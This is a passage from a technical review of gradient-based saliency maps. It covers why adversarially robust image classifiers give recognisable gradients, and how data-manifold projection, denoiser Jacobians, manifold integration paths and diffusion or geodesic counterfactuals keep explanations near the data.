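The pattern was similar across training methods, as expected from the argument about penalties. However, the gradient can still lie mostly off the manifold when the classifier is less sensitive to off-manifold steps, because there are many more off-manifold directions. An image has 3,072 inputs, so with 128 tangent directions there are 2,944 off-manifold ones. If equal small steps of both kinds have the same average effect, only 4% of the gradient's squared length is on the manifold, which is the chance level. If an off-manifold step has a third of the effect of an on-manifold one, the on-manifold share is still only 28%.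 It would reach 90% only if an off-manifold step had about 7% of the effect.

By the same calculation, the unregularised networks' gradients would be less aligned with the manifold than a random vector, but Bordt and colleagues had found slightly more alignment than chance on CIFAR-10. Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Bordt and colleagues trained their classifiers on autoencoder reconstructions and projected the gradients directly, whereas the later experiment measured responses to finite steps.

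### Comparing the gradient with the score

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju also replaced the judgement by eye with a measurement. If a denoiser $D$ turns a noisy image into an estimate of the clean one, the score of the density blurred with noise $\sigma$ is

$$\nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x) = \frac{D(x,\sigma) - x}{\sigma^2} .$$

They computed this score with a diffusion model and compared it with each network's gradient using LPIPS, a measure of how similarly AlexNet responds to two pictures. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. It also rose with robustness for adversarially trained ImageNet networks. On 64 × 64 pixel ImageNet, where they also trained excessively robust networks, the similarity rose and then fell at the highest levels of robustness.

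They acknowledge that the score is only a proxy for the gradient of an ideal classifier. In their theory, the ideal gradient leaves out the distractor, but the score of a class includes it because some backgrounds are more probable than others. They also chose the noise level that made the estimated score look best, before comparing it with any classifier. A high similarity therefore shows that a gradient resembles a clean-looking image score, which is weaker evidence than a match with the ideal classifier's gradient.

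For the main CIFAR-10 comparison, they summed the gradients of all ten logits and compared the result with the score of the distribution of all images. They found the same pattern when they compared the gradient of the predicted class's logit with a class-conditional score. But both gradients can change while the predictions stay the same, so they may not reveal much about the network's decisions.

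Another experiment, similar in design to BlockMNIST, used images with an MNIST digit as the signal and the letter A, placed above or below it and unrelated to the label, as the distractor. An ordinary ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained one. The robust network's gradients were also recognisable. This supports the hypothesis more directly than the CIFAR-10 results, because the relevant part of each image was known in advance.

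A gradient can lie in the tangent space and still be unrecognisable. A tangent vector may combine a slight turn of the head, a change of lighting and a different background, and the combination need not look like any class. Results from the excessively robust networks also suggest this, because their gradients became less similar to the score even as the penalty on off-manifold sensitivity grew stronger. Low off-manifold sensitivity may therefore be necessary for a recognisable gradient, but it is probably not sufficient.

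### Smoother decision boundaries

Another explanation depends on the shape of the decision boundary and does not require a data manifold. A linear classifier's gradient is perpendicular to its boundary. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient at an image is perpendicular to the boundary it would have if the linear piece around that image extended everywhere. The nearest real boundary may lie in another piece and have a different orientation. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2022) argues that robust networks have smoother boundaries, so their gradients are closer to the normal, the vector perpendicular to the nearest boundary.

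Suppose the gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance and the nearest point on the decision boundary is $d$ away. The gradient at the image then differs from the gradient at that point by at most $Kd$. Robust training increases $d$, so this bound tightens only if $K$ falls faster than $d$ grows. Wang and colleagues proved that, for single-layer networks with randomised smoothing, the bound shrinks as the noise increases.

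They also measured the difference in ResNet50 networks, using several attacks to find a nearby boundary point. On ImageNet, the average Euclidean distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for the ordinary network, 0.41 for a network trained against Euclidean attacks, and 2.25 and 1.61 for two networks trained against per-pixel attacks. But this distance depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions. Robust networks tend to have shorter gradients, so the distance would fall even if the angle stayed the same.

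Another of their results is evidence against the explanation. If an ordinary network's map is noisy because its gradient doesn't point along the boundary's normal, computing the gradient at the boundary should give a cleaner map. In the ordinary ImageNet network, 47% of this boundary map fell inside the box around the object, the same as for the usual saliency map. In the Euclidean-trained network, both maps had 60% inside the box. Robust training evidently changed the orientation of the boundary itself, so an ordinary network's boundary normals may be as noisy as its gradients.

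Wang and colleagues conclude that a single boundary may not provide enough information. For the ordinary network, a version of integrated gradients that starts at the boundary point put 54% of the map inside the box, compared with 55% for SmoothGrad.

### Sparse gradients

Robust training might also make a map look cleaner simply by concentrating it on fewer pixels. When an attack can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, adversarial training approximately adds $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_1$ to the loss, where the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the entries' magnitudes. Penalties on this norm are known to push many entries to zero. Reducing an entry from 0.01 to 0 lowers the penalty as much as reducing one from 1 to 0.99, whereas the first change barely lowers a squared penalty.

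In October 2026, Lunk and colleagues derived such an effect for two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They analysed a variant of adversarial training with weight decay. As the numbers of images and neurons grow and the attack size and weight decay shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach, at least along a subsequence, a function that minimises the expected loss. If several functions do so, the limit is one that minimises

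$$\int \lVert \nabla_x f(x) \rVert_1\, p(x)\, dx + \alpha\, [f]_{\mathcal B} ,$$

where $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the weights of an infinitely wide network must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack size.

This choice matters only if more than one function minimises the expected loss. In the toy example, both labels are equally likely in a central square, so predicting the more likely label does not determine the answer there. But with cross-entropy and a density that is positive everywhere, only one function minimises the expected loss, so in the limit the penalty does not affect which function is chosen. For networks trained with cross-entropy and a fixed attack size, the first-order penalty is a more direct explanation than the theorem.

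To measure sparsity regardless of the gradient's length, Lunk and colleagues used Hoyer's formula,

$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert g \rVert_1 / \lVert g \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1} ,$$

which is 0 when all entries have the same magnitude and 1 when only one entry is not zero. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, stronger training against per-pixel attacks increased it. For networks with one hidden layer that distinguished frogs from ships, it averaged about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after the variant. Independent Gaussian numbers would score about 0.21 for images of this size, so these gradients were sparser than the ordinary ones without being sparse in absolute terms. In the ImageNet network, too, very few entries were exactly zero.

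As the theory predicts, training against Euclidean attacks did not increase Hoyer sparsity. But the networks that Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju trained against Euclidean attacks still had recognisable gradients, so sparsity cannot be the general reason why robust networks have them. It can explain why saliency maps from networks trained against per-pixel attacks look especially uncluttered.

Lunk and colleagues also computed maps for the wrong classes. For a photograph of a hummingbird, the robust networks' gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" were also structured. Some of the visible structure may therefore come from the image and carry little information about what distinguishes the class.

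### Smoothing the network's internal features

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports experiments from March 2026 that compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first convolutional or residual block, the smoothing step blurred each feature map (the grid of responses produced by one filter), mixed the blurred maps, and added the result to the originals. The researchers added this step to dampen rapid fluctuations that pass from the features into the gradient.

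| Measurement | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10 map sparsity (Gini index) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Imagenette accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette accuracy under attack | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| Imagenette map sparsity (Gini index) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

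Adversarial training made the maps change less when noise was added to the image, and adding smoothing reduced the change further. But adversarial training worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. This ratio, for which lower is better, rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST. With smoothing it was 2.54 and 11.77, still worse than after ordinary training. Robust training makes the logits change less, so the ratio can rise even if the map changes no more than before.

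The cleaner maps were only slightly better at identifying the pixels that mattered. Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far accuracy fell, with higher scores for larger falls. On CIFAR-10, saliency maps scored 0.20 after ordinary training, 0.23 after adversarial training, and 0.24 after adversarial training with a smoothing block. On Imagenette, the scores were 0.13, 0.13 and 0.19. The main comparison did not include an ordinarily trained network with the smoothing block, so it cannot show what smoothing would achieve without adversarial training.

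People noticed a much larger difference. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated each map from 1 to 5 on how well it explained the decision. The averages were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. In a direct comparison, 58% found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% chose the ordinary network's. Some described the adversarially trained network's maps as sharper but incomplete.

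The students also said the maps from both robust networks made them trust the classification more, with averages of 3.08 and 3.14 against 2.02 for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, those two networks misclassified about twice as many unaltered test images as the ordinary one.

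## How can a density model keep an explanation near the data?

Researchers use density models to constrain explanations in four ways. They project the gradient onto a generator's tangent space, pass it through a denoiser, integrate it along a path of realistic images, or search for a realistic image that the classifier scores differently. In simple Gaussian cases, several of these methods amount to multiplying the gradient by the covariance of the data, which shrinks it in directions where images vary little. The researcher controls the amount of shrinkage through a setting such as the noise level or the size of the generator's code.

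### Projection and latent gradients

The most direct method deletes the gradient's off-manifold component. Let $J$ again be the Jacobian of a generator $G$ with respect to its code $z$ of $k$ numbers. An encoder finds a code whose output is close to the image, and backpropagation gives the gradient $g$ of the class's logit at that output. The projected map is

$$Pg, \qquad P = J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top .$$

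To compute the projection, one solves $(J^\top J)a = J^\top g$ for the $k$ numbers in $a$ and sums the columns of $J$ weighted by those numbers. The result, $Ja$, is the vector in the tangent space closest to $g$. The correction that Majdandzic and colleagues applied to DNA sequences is such a projection, onto a tangent space they knew exactly.

Many methods follow the gradient in the space of codes instead. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f(G(z))$ with respect to $z$ is $J^\top g$. A step of size $\eta$ along this latent gradient changes the code by $\eta J^\top g$ and, to first order, the image by $\eta JJ^\top g$. Both $Pg$ and $JJ^\top g$ lie in the tangent space, but they weight its directions differently. The singular value decomposition of $J$ supplies perpendicular unit vectors $u_i$ that span the tangent space, and numbers $s_i$ that measure how far the image moves along $u_i$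 for a unit change in the code. In these terms,

$$Pg = \sum_i (u_i^\top g)\,u_i, \qquad JJ^\top g = \sum_i s_i^2\,(u_i^\top g)\,u_i .$$

Suppose a unit change in the code moves the image by 10 when it alters the lighting and by 1 when it alters the mouth, and the classifier is equally sensitive to equal image distances in both directions. A small step along the latent gradient then moves the image 100 times as far in the lighting direction as in the mouth direction, while the projection gives the two directions equal weight.

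This weighting is meaningful if the generator draws its codes from a standard normal distribution. For a linear generator, $JJ^\top$ is then the covariance matrix of the generated images, so the latent gradient emphasises changes that are common in the data. The projection ignores how common a change is. Rescaling the code changes the latent gradient but not the projection.

Projection and the latent gradient can give very different results on the two Gaussian classes from earlier. Within each class, the coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the ideal classifier has the gradient $(2, 200)$. A generator for one class with two code numbers has the Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$. Its columns span the whole plane, so projection leaves the gradient at $(2, 200)$. A step in the code along the latent gradient instead moves the image along $(2, 0.02)$. If the generator has only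 one code number and covers only the wide coordinate, the projection is $(2, 0)$. The code size therefore determines whether projection keeps the narrow coordinate in full or removes it.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares latent gradients with a method by Pegios and co-authors that corrects them for the generator's geometry. The correction multiplies the latent gradient by $(J^\top J)^{-1}$, so the image moves along $Pg$ to first order. For a variational autoencoder, the method adds a term that shortens steps where the decoder's uncertainty changes quickly. The paper uses both methods to change a VGG-19 classifier's predictions for photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, with StyleGAN2 as the generator.

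The latent gradient changed the predicted class in 92% of cases and the corrected version in 96%. The corrected version's images were more realistic, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 12.9 against 23.5 for the latent gradient. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images in a pretrained network's features, and lower is better. The corrected version also changed the photographs less, with an average perceptual distance of 0.61 against 0.93. These results compare the directions as steps for editing an image, so they do not show which one gives the better saliency map.

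Latent gradients produced distorted faces and leaves by moving the codes to places that were rare or absent in the generator's training. Zaher and colleagues attribute the distortion, less exactly, to steps that leave the data manifold, but the generator produced all of these images, so they lie on its surface. A tangent space specifies the directions in which an image can change, but not how far it can change and remain probable.

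### The Jacobian of a denoiser

A denoiser can shrink the gradient by degrees. Let $y = x + \sigma\epsilon$ be an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The denoiser with the smallest mean squared error returns the average of all clean images that could have produced $y$, each weighted by its probability:

$$D(y) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = \frac{\int x\,p(x)\,e^{-\lVert y-x\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}dx}{\int p(x)\,e^{-\lVert y-x\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}dx} .$$

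To explain a classifier $f$, one runs the denoiser on $y$, classifies the result and backpropagates through both networks. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_y f(D(y)) = \left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial y}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla f(D(y)) .$$

The exponential in $D(y)$ has the logarithmic derivative $(x-y)/\sigma^2$ with respect to $y$. The quotient rule therefore gives the denoiser's Jacobian:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[x(x-y)^\top \mid y\big] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x-y)^\top \mid y\big]\Big) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x \mid y)}{\sigma^2} .$$

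The posterior covariance $\operatorname{Cov}(x \mid y)$ describes how the possible clean images differ from one another. The denoiser removes the part of the gradient along directions in which these images don't differ, and leaves the gradient almost unchanged along directions in which they vary as much as the noise does.

For a single Gaussian class with variance $v$ along some coordinate, the posterior variance is $v\sigma^2/(v+\sigma^2)$, so the denoiser multiplies that component of the gradient by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$. With variances of 1 and 0.0001, the gradient $(2, 200)$ becomes about $(1.98, 1.98)$ at $\sigma = 0.1$ and $(1.00, 0.02)$ at $\sigma = 1$.

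| What happens to the gradient (2, 200) | Result |
|---|---|
| Projection, two code numbers | (2, 200) |
| Projection, one code number | (2, 0) |
| Latent gradient, two code numbers | (2, 0.02) |
| Denoiser, noise 0.01 | (2.00, 100) |
| Denoiser, noise 0.1 | (1.98, 1.98) |
| Denoiser, noise 1 | (1.00, 0.02) |

The noise level therefore determines what counts as off the data. At noise 0.01, the narrow coordinate still dominates the map. At noise 1, it has almost disappeared, although it predicts the class as well as the wide one does. Nothing in the data makes either level the correct one. A denoiser trained on both classes would behave a little differently at an ambiguous point, because the clean image could belong to either class, so the posterior covariance would include the difference between the classes.

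In this example, the denoised gradient equals the gradient of an ideal classifier of noisy images. Adding noise raises each coordinate's variance from $v$ to $v + \sigma^2$, so for means $m$ and $-m$ the ideal gradient in each coordinate is $2m/(v+\sigma^2)$, the same as the denoised gradient. At least in this example, a denoiser can therefore replace retraining the classifier on noisy images.

### A correction for linear models

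At high noise levels, the noisy image carries almost no information about the clean one, so the posterior covariance approaches the covariance $\Sigma$ of the data. The denoised gradient then points along $\Sigma g$. For a linear model with weights $w$, this is the direction that Haufe and co-authors recommended for interpreting models of brain recordings. They proposed replacing the weights with the pattern

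$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\operatorname{Var}(w^\top x)} ,$$

which is the covariance of each input with the model's output, divided by the output's variance.

Suppose one sensor records a signal plus a disturbance, $x_1 = s + d$, and another records only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. If $s$ and $d$ are independent with variance 1, the model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly, with weights $(1, -1)$. The covariance matrix and the corrected weights are

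$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The pattern correctly assigns the signal to the first sensor alone, although the model needs both sensors. In the Gaussian example, $\Sigma g$ is $(2, 0.02)$, which is the difference between the class means. A linear generator's latent gradient points in the same direction.

The covariance correction uses the same matrix for every image. At moderate noise, a denoiser's Jacobian depends on the image, because only images that could have produced the noisy image $y$ contribute to the posterior covariance. A change that is common among landscapes may therefore be left out of the map for a face.

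### Guiding image generators through a denoiser

Classifier guidance adds a classifier's gradient to each step of a diffusion model, so it tests whether denoising makes that gradient more useful. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to recognise the label "female", one on clean faces and the other on faces with added noise. The accuracy of the network trained on clean faces fell to chance within the first 100 of the diffusion model's 400 noise steps, but it stayed high at much stronger noise when a denoiser first estimated the clean image.

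Another experiment measured the stability of the gradients by adding the same noise pattern to a face at two neighbouring strengths, then dividing the change in the gradient by the change in the image. Passing the gradient through the denoiser made it much more stable, but still less stable than the gradient of the network trained on noise. A moving average, which at each step kept 99% of the previous average and added 1% of the new gradient, removed this difference at low to moderate noise.

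Guidance with the ordinary network's raw gradient produced no usable images, but it worked with the denoiser. With both the denoiser and the moving average, the generated faces had a class-specific FID of 13.9, better than with the network trained on noise. On an artificial dataset of sports balls, the same combination raised the share of images that the classifier labelled as baseballs from 30% to 91% and lowered the class-specific FID from 155 to 19.

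The guiding classifier supplied those labels, so an image that fooled it would count as a success. The FID does not depend on that classifier and is better evidence. Vaeth and colleagues tested only one classifier architecture. Their moving average combines gradients from different images produced during generation, so it could not be used directly as a saliency map for one photograph.

Huang, Lin and colleagues extended guidance to flow models, which carry noise to an image along a smooth trajectory. Their paper, *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026), uses a flow map $X_t$, a network that jumps from the state at time $t$ straight to the finished image. The guidance is

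$$u = \lambda\, \left(\frac{\partial X_t}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla r\big(X_t(x)\big) ,$$

where $r$ is a reward, a score for qualities such as how well a picture matches its caption. If every finished image lies on a smooth manifold, the columns of the flow map's Jacobian are tangent to it. A reward gradient perpendicular to the manifold then has a zero product with every column, so it has no effect on the guidance.

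Huang and colleagues call this a projection, but the Jacobian also rescales the tangent directions, as a latent gradient does. They show that replacing the flow map in their formula with a single large step along the flow gives a common form of denoiser guidance. For the usual straight-line schedule, that step ends at the average of the possible clean images, which can be blurrier than any real image. The flow map instead returns one particular image.

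On GenEval, a test of whether images show the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions, the unguided flow map scored 0.668. Guidance with 100 network evaluations raised this to 0.766 without the Jacobian and to 0.800 with it. Generating many images and keeping the one with the highest reward scored 0.758 with 128 evaluations.

The Jacobian helped less in sharpening blurry pictures of dogs and restoring missing parts. The reward in these tasks was the squared error against a measurement of a real image, so the images with the best reward were already near the data. In the fourfold enlargement task, FID (lower is better) was 25.5 without the Jacobian and 29.5 with it, though using the Jacobian reproduced the original pixels slightly more accurately. The Jacobian apparently matters most when a neural network computes the reward, since such a reward can be high far from any real image.

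Even with perpendicular components removed, Huang and colleagues saw artefacts and less varied images when guidance continued to the end of the trajectory. Guiding only the first quarter gave better GenEval scores. Backpropagating through the flow map took about 48 GB of graphics memory at 512 × 512 pixels. These experiments concern generation, and the rewards were preference models instead of ordinary classifiers, so they support the geometry behind denoised gradients more than they support using those gradients as explanations.

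### Integrating along a path near the data

Integrated gradients collects gradients along a path $\gamma$ from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the image $x$. Input $i$ receives the attribution

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

By the chain rule, the terms for all inputs add up to the rate at which $f$ changes along the path, so the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. This property is called completeness. The usual path is a straight line, which passes through dimmed copies of the photograph if the baseline is black, or blends of the two photographs if the baseline is another photograph. Many of the gradients therefore come from images unlike the training data.

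Completeness does not determine which path to take. For $f = x_1x_2$, the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives each input an attribution of ½. A path that changes $x_1$ first gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0 and $x_2$ an attribution of 1, because the product stays at 0 until $x_2$ changes. If the data include $(1,0)$ but never $(0,1)$, only the path that changes $x_1$ first runs through observed points. The path that stays near the data here gives different attributions to two inputs that the function treats identically.

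Manifold versions of integrated gradients use a generator to choose the path. They look for a curve of codes $z(t)$ between the codes of the baseline and the image that minimises the energy

$$E = \tfrac12 \int_0^1 \left\lVert \frac{d}{dt}\,G(z(t)) \right\rVert^2 dt .$$

The solution is a geodesic, a locally shortest path on the generator's surface. In practice, one places a chain of codes between the endpoints, adjusts them to reduce the squared differences between successive images, then sums the gradients along the chain. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) describes Manifold Integrated Gradients as integrating along geodesics that a deep generative model induces.

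When Zaher and colleagues interpolated between photographs with StyleGAN2, minimising pixel distance along the path still produced incoherent blends midway. The energy they minimised penalises length but ignores density, so the path can take a shortcut through improbable images if the generator can produce them.

A path on the manifold does not remove the off-manifold component of the gradient from the map. Because $\gamma'$ is tangent to the manifold, this component adds nothing to the *sum* of the attributions, but it can change each of them. Take the earlier example of two-pixel images on a curve with tangent $(0.8, 0.6)$ and a gradient of $(1, -1)$. Per unit of distance along the curve, the two pixels receive 0.8 and −0.6, which add up to 0.2. If we used only the on-manifold component, $(0.16, 0.12)$, they would receive about 0.13 and 0.07, with the same sum. A path near the data controls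 where we evaluate the gradient, but to eliminate off-manifold sensitivity we also need to project the gradient in the integrand.

### Paths that follow the classifier

Some methods choose a better path without modelling the data. Geodesic Integrated Gradients, by Salek and Enguehard, measures distance with the classifier's Jacobian and approximates the shortest path using either a graph of neighbouring points or sampling.

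Martino and Tschiatschek's method, FRInGe, defines the path in terms of the classifier's predicted probabilities. The path starts at the prediction $p$ for the image and goes towards the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. It follows the geodesic of the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures how distinguishable two probability distributions are. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, and the geodesic is an arc of a great circle between two such vectors.

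At each waypoint on this arc, the method adjusts the image until the classifier's prediction roughly matches the waypoint. It measures the size of an adjustment by its effect on the prediction, through the matrix

$$F = J_f^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J_f ,$$

where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the image. It then integrates the gradient of the class's logit along the resulting sequence of images.

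Martino and Tschiatschek compared attribution methods on six ImageNet networks. Their main measure, MAS-insertion, restores pixels in order of attribution and gives higher scores when the cumulative attribution tracks the classifier's confidence more closely. FRInGe had the highest average score on five of the networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for straight-line integrated gradients and 0.577 for a version that gradually blurs the image. The blurring version did better when only the order of the pixels counted, perhaps because the test also replaced pixels with blurred ones.

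FRInGe does contain a simple image prior. It penalises $\lVert Lx\rVert^2$, where $L$ measures differences between neighbouring pixels, and it also smooths each adjustment. The penalty is equivalent to the negative log density of a Gaussian that favours smooth images. Without these two smoothness terms, the images along the path became speckled and the scores fell, so the classifier's geometry alone did not keep the changes smooth. The path also sometimes ends before reaching the uniform prediction, and the attributions then explain the change to the image where it ended.

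The method of Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, has no comparable safeguard. It starts at the image and repeatedly moves it so that the classifier's internal representation approaches that of a reference image from another class. With $h$ for the representation, $x_j$ for the image at step $j$ and $x^r$ for the reference, the attribution is

$$A_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial x_i} \times \frac{\partial \lVert h(x_j) - h(x^r)\rVert^2}{\partial x_i} \times \frac{\eta}{W_j} ,$$

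where $\eta$ is the step size and $W_j$ normalises the gradient's length. Zhuo and Ge argue that the second gradient filters noise from the first, because it highlights the features that distinguish the two classes. But nothing in the objective keeps $x_j$ realistic, and an attacker could use the same steps to imitate the reference's representation. If both gradients are large in the same off-manifold directions, their product will emphasise those directions.

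### A path through real cases

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) replaces the generator with training examples. The classifier predicts Parkinson's disease from a brain scan and 1,654 genetic variants. Each variant has the value 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of the alternative version a person carries. The network looks up a learned vector for each value, so a value of 0.5 has no vector, and the gradient does not exist along a straight line between genotypes.

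The method connects each person in the training set to the five with the most similar genotypes. It picks a healthy person as the baseline, finds the shortest route through this graph to the patient, and integrates the gradient along straight segments between the learned vectors of successive people. The attributions for each segment add up to the difference in output between its ends, so the attributions for the whole route add up to the difference between the baseline and the patient, and completeness holds. Changing one variant at a time and adding the effects would not guarantee this. For $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, resetting either input to 0 lowers the output by 1, so the effects total 2 although the output is only 1.

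The path through real people was more probable under a model of the genotypes than a straight line between the learned vectors, with an integrated negative log-likelihood of 12.3 instead of 41.7. Its average gradient was 1.12, compared with 2.81 for the straight line, and the gradient's variance between steps was 0.09, compared with 0.87. The explanations from the two paths shared only 38 of their top 100 variants.

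One test of the rankings resets the highest-ranked variants and measures how quickly the prediction falls. A faster fall gives a smaller area under the curve, which was 0.39 for the new method and 0.48 for straight-line integrated gradients. A Shapley method, which averages a variant's effect over many combinations of the others and takes replacement values from real people, also scored 0.39, so a method can make use of observed cases without following a path.

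In artificial data with 30 planted variants, the correct answer was known. When the variants interacted, the new method found them with an average precision of 0.57 after training on 2,000 examples, compared with 0.31 for straight-line integrated gradients. When their effects were additive, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61, as expected if the path matters only for interactions. With 200 examples, more than the real study had for training, the new method scored 0.19 on interacting variants. Niwarthana and colleagues therefore warn against treating the top variants in the Parkinson's data as causes.

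To avoid crediting variants that the baseline and the patient share, the route may use only people who match both wherever the two agree. This is hard to satisfy in such a small cohort. A patient differed from the baseline at 612 variants on average, so an intermediate person would have to match both at about 1,040 others, which unrelated people would hardly ever do. If no such person exists, the method falls back to a straight segment with no real cases in between. Niwarthana and colleagues report an average route of 4.1 segments, which is surprisingly long under this restriction, but they do not show how often the fallback occurred.

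### Searching for a probable image

Instead of colouring pixels, an explanation can show a changed image that the classifier scores higher for some class. To keep it realistic, one adds a density term and maximises

$$f_c(x) + \lambda \log p(x) ,$$

where $f_c$ is the class score. Gradient ascent repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\big(\nabla f_c(x) + \lambda \nabla \log p(x)\big) .$$

The score $\nabla \log p(x)$, which a denoiser can estimate, moves the image back toward higher density when it becomes improbable. To make the result resemble a particular photograph, one also subtracts a penalty for its distance from that photograph.

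The Gaussian classes show what the density term does. Let $f_c$ be the log-odds of the positive class, with gradient $g = (2, 200)$, and let $p$ be the density of the negative class, which has its mean at $(-1, -0.01)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -0.01 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\Sigma g = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -0.01 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0.02 \end{pmatrix} .$$

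The search again moves along the covariance-corrected gradient. With $\lambda = 2$ it stops halfway between the classes, at the classifier's decision boundary, and with $\lambda = 1$ it reaches the centre of the positive class. With a smaller $\lambda$ it overshoots the centre and exaggerates the difference between the classes.

If we look instead for the nearest point at which the classifier is undecided, the image moves by only 0.02, almost entirely along the narrow coordinate, which puts it two standard deviations from the class mean in that coordinate. The halfway point is 50 times as far away but more probable, because it is only one standard deviation from the mean in each coordinate. Minimizing pixel distance alone therefore gives an adversarial example, and adding the density term makes the search produce a change of class instead.

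### Image priors in feature visualisation

Feature visualisation uses the same objective to synthesise an image that raises a class score or activates a neuron, without starting from a photograph. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted $\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$ from the logit. Up to a constant, this adds the log density of a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, so $\Sigma g$ is a multiple of $g$. The penalty limits the image's contrast but does not favour realistic patterns over noise.

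Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels corresponds to a Gaussian with more variance in smooth patterns than in finely alternating ones. This suppresses speckle but does not distinguish a face from a smooth blur. A generator or a denoiser can represent much more specific structure, but it is harder to know how much of the resulting picture comes from the classifier and how much from the density model.

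Even under a good density model, the most probable image may be atypical and so look unnatural. The peak of a Gaussian, for example, is the average image, which has none of the variation that every actual sample shows. Diffusion models avoid this by adding new noise as they generate, which yields typical images instead of the most probable one.

### Counterfactuals from diffusion models and geodesics

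To make a diffusion counterfactual, one adds an intermediate amount of noise to a photograph, then removes it step by step while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards another class. Adding more noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original. According to Vaeth and colleagues, Augustin and co-authors adapted this approach to ordinary classifiers by passing the gradient through a denoiser and using a robust classifier to restrict the gradient. The resulting image may therefore show features that the robust classifier favours but the ordinary one does not.

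Vaeth and colleagues' guidance did not need a robust classifier. For larger face images, they generated each pair from the same random noise, once with guidance and once without, so that the pair shows a change of class. Male faces shifted slightly towards the classifier's "female" class, and the classifier assigned more than 99% of the guided images to it.

In January 2026, Zaher and colleagues proposed perceptual geodesics, which combine a counterfactual search with a path. They measure distance between images by the activations $h_l$ in several layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For a chain of codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$, the energy is

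$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_l w_l\, \big\lVert h_l(G(z_{i+1})) - h_l(G(z_i)) \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $w_l$ keeps large layers from dominating. The chain initially runs from the photograph's code to that of a real image of the target class, and the method adjusts the codes in between to lower the energy. It then frees the far end and adds the classifier's loss for the target class, with a weight that grows over time. At intervals, it cuts the chain at the point nearest the photograph that the classifier already assigns to the target class. This pulls the result towards the original.

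This objective has no explicit log density term. The generator limits which images are possible, and the robust features penalize abrupt or imperceptible changes. Zaher and colleagues compared the results with those of other latent methods on the animal photographs. The semantic margin in the table is positive if an image lies among real images of the target class in a robust network's features. The robust FID also uses such features.

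| Method | Classified as target | Robust FID | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent gradient with pixel-distance penalty | 98% | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| Latent gradient | 92% | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| Corrected with pixel geometry | 96% | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| Corrected with the classifier's feature geometry | 94% | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| Perceptual geodesic | 95% | 9.1 | 0.74 |

All five methods nearly always change the prediction, so the success rate can't be used to judge the quality of the explanation. The pixel-distance penalty succeeds most often but has the worst semantic margin, as expected of adversarial examples. Perceptual geodesics do much better on both robust measures, but they optimise distances in a robust network's features, and these measures rely on similar features. They also start from a real image of the target class, which the other methods don't use, so part of their advantage may come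 from the starting point. On the ordinary FID, their lead over the best alternative is smaller, at 8.3 against 12.7.

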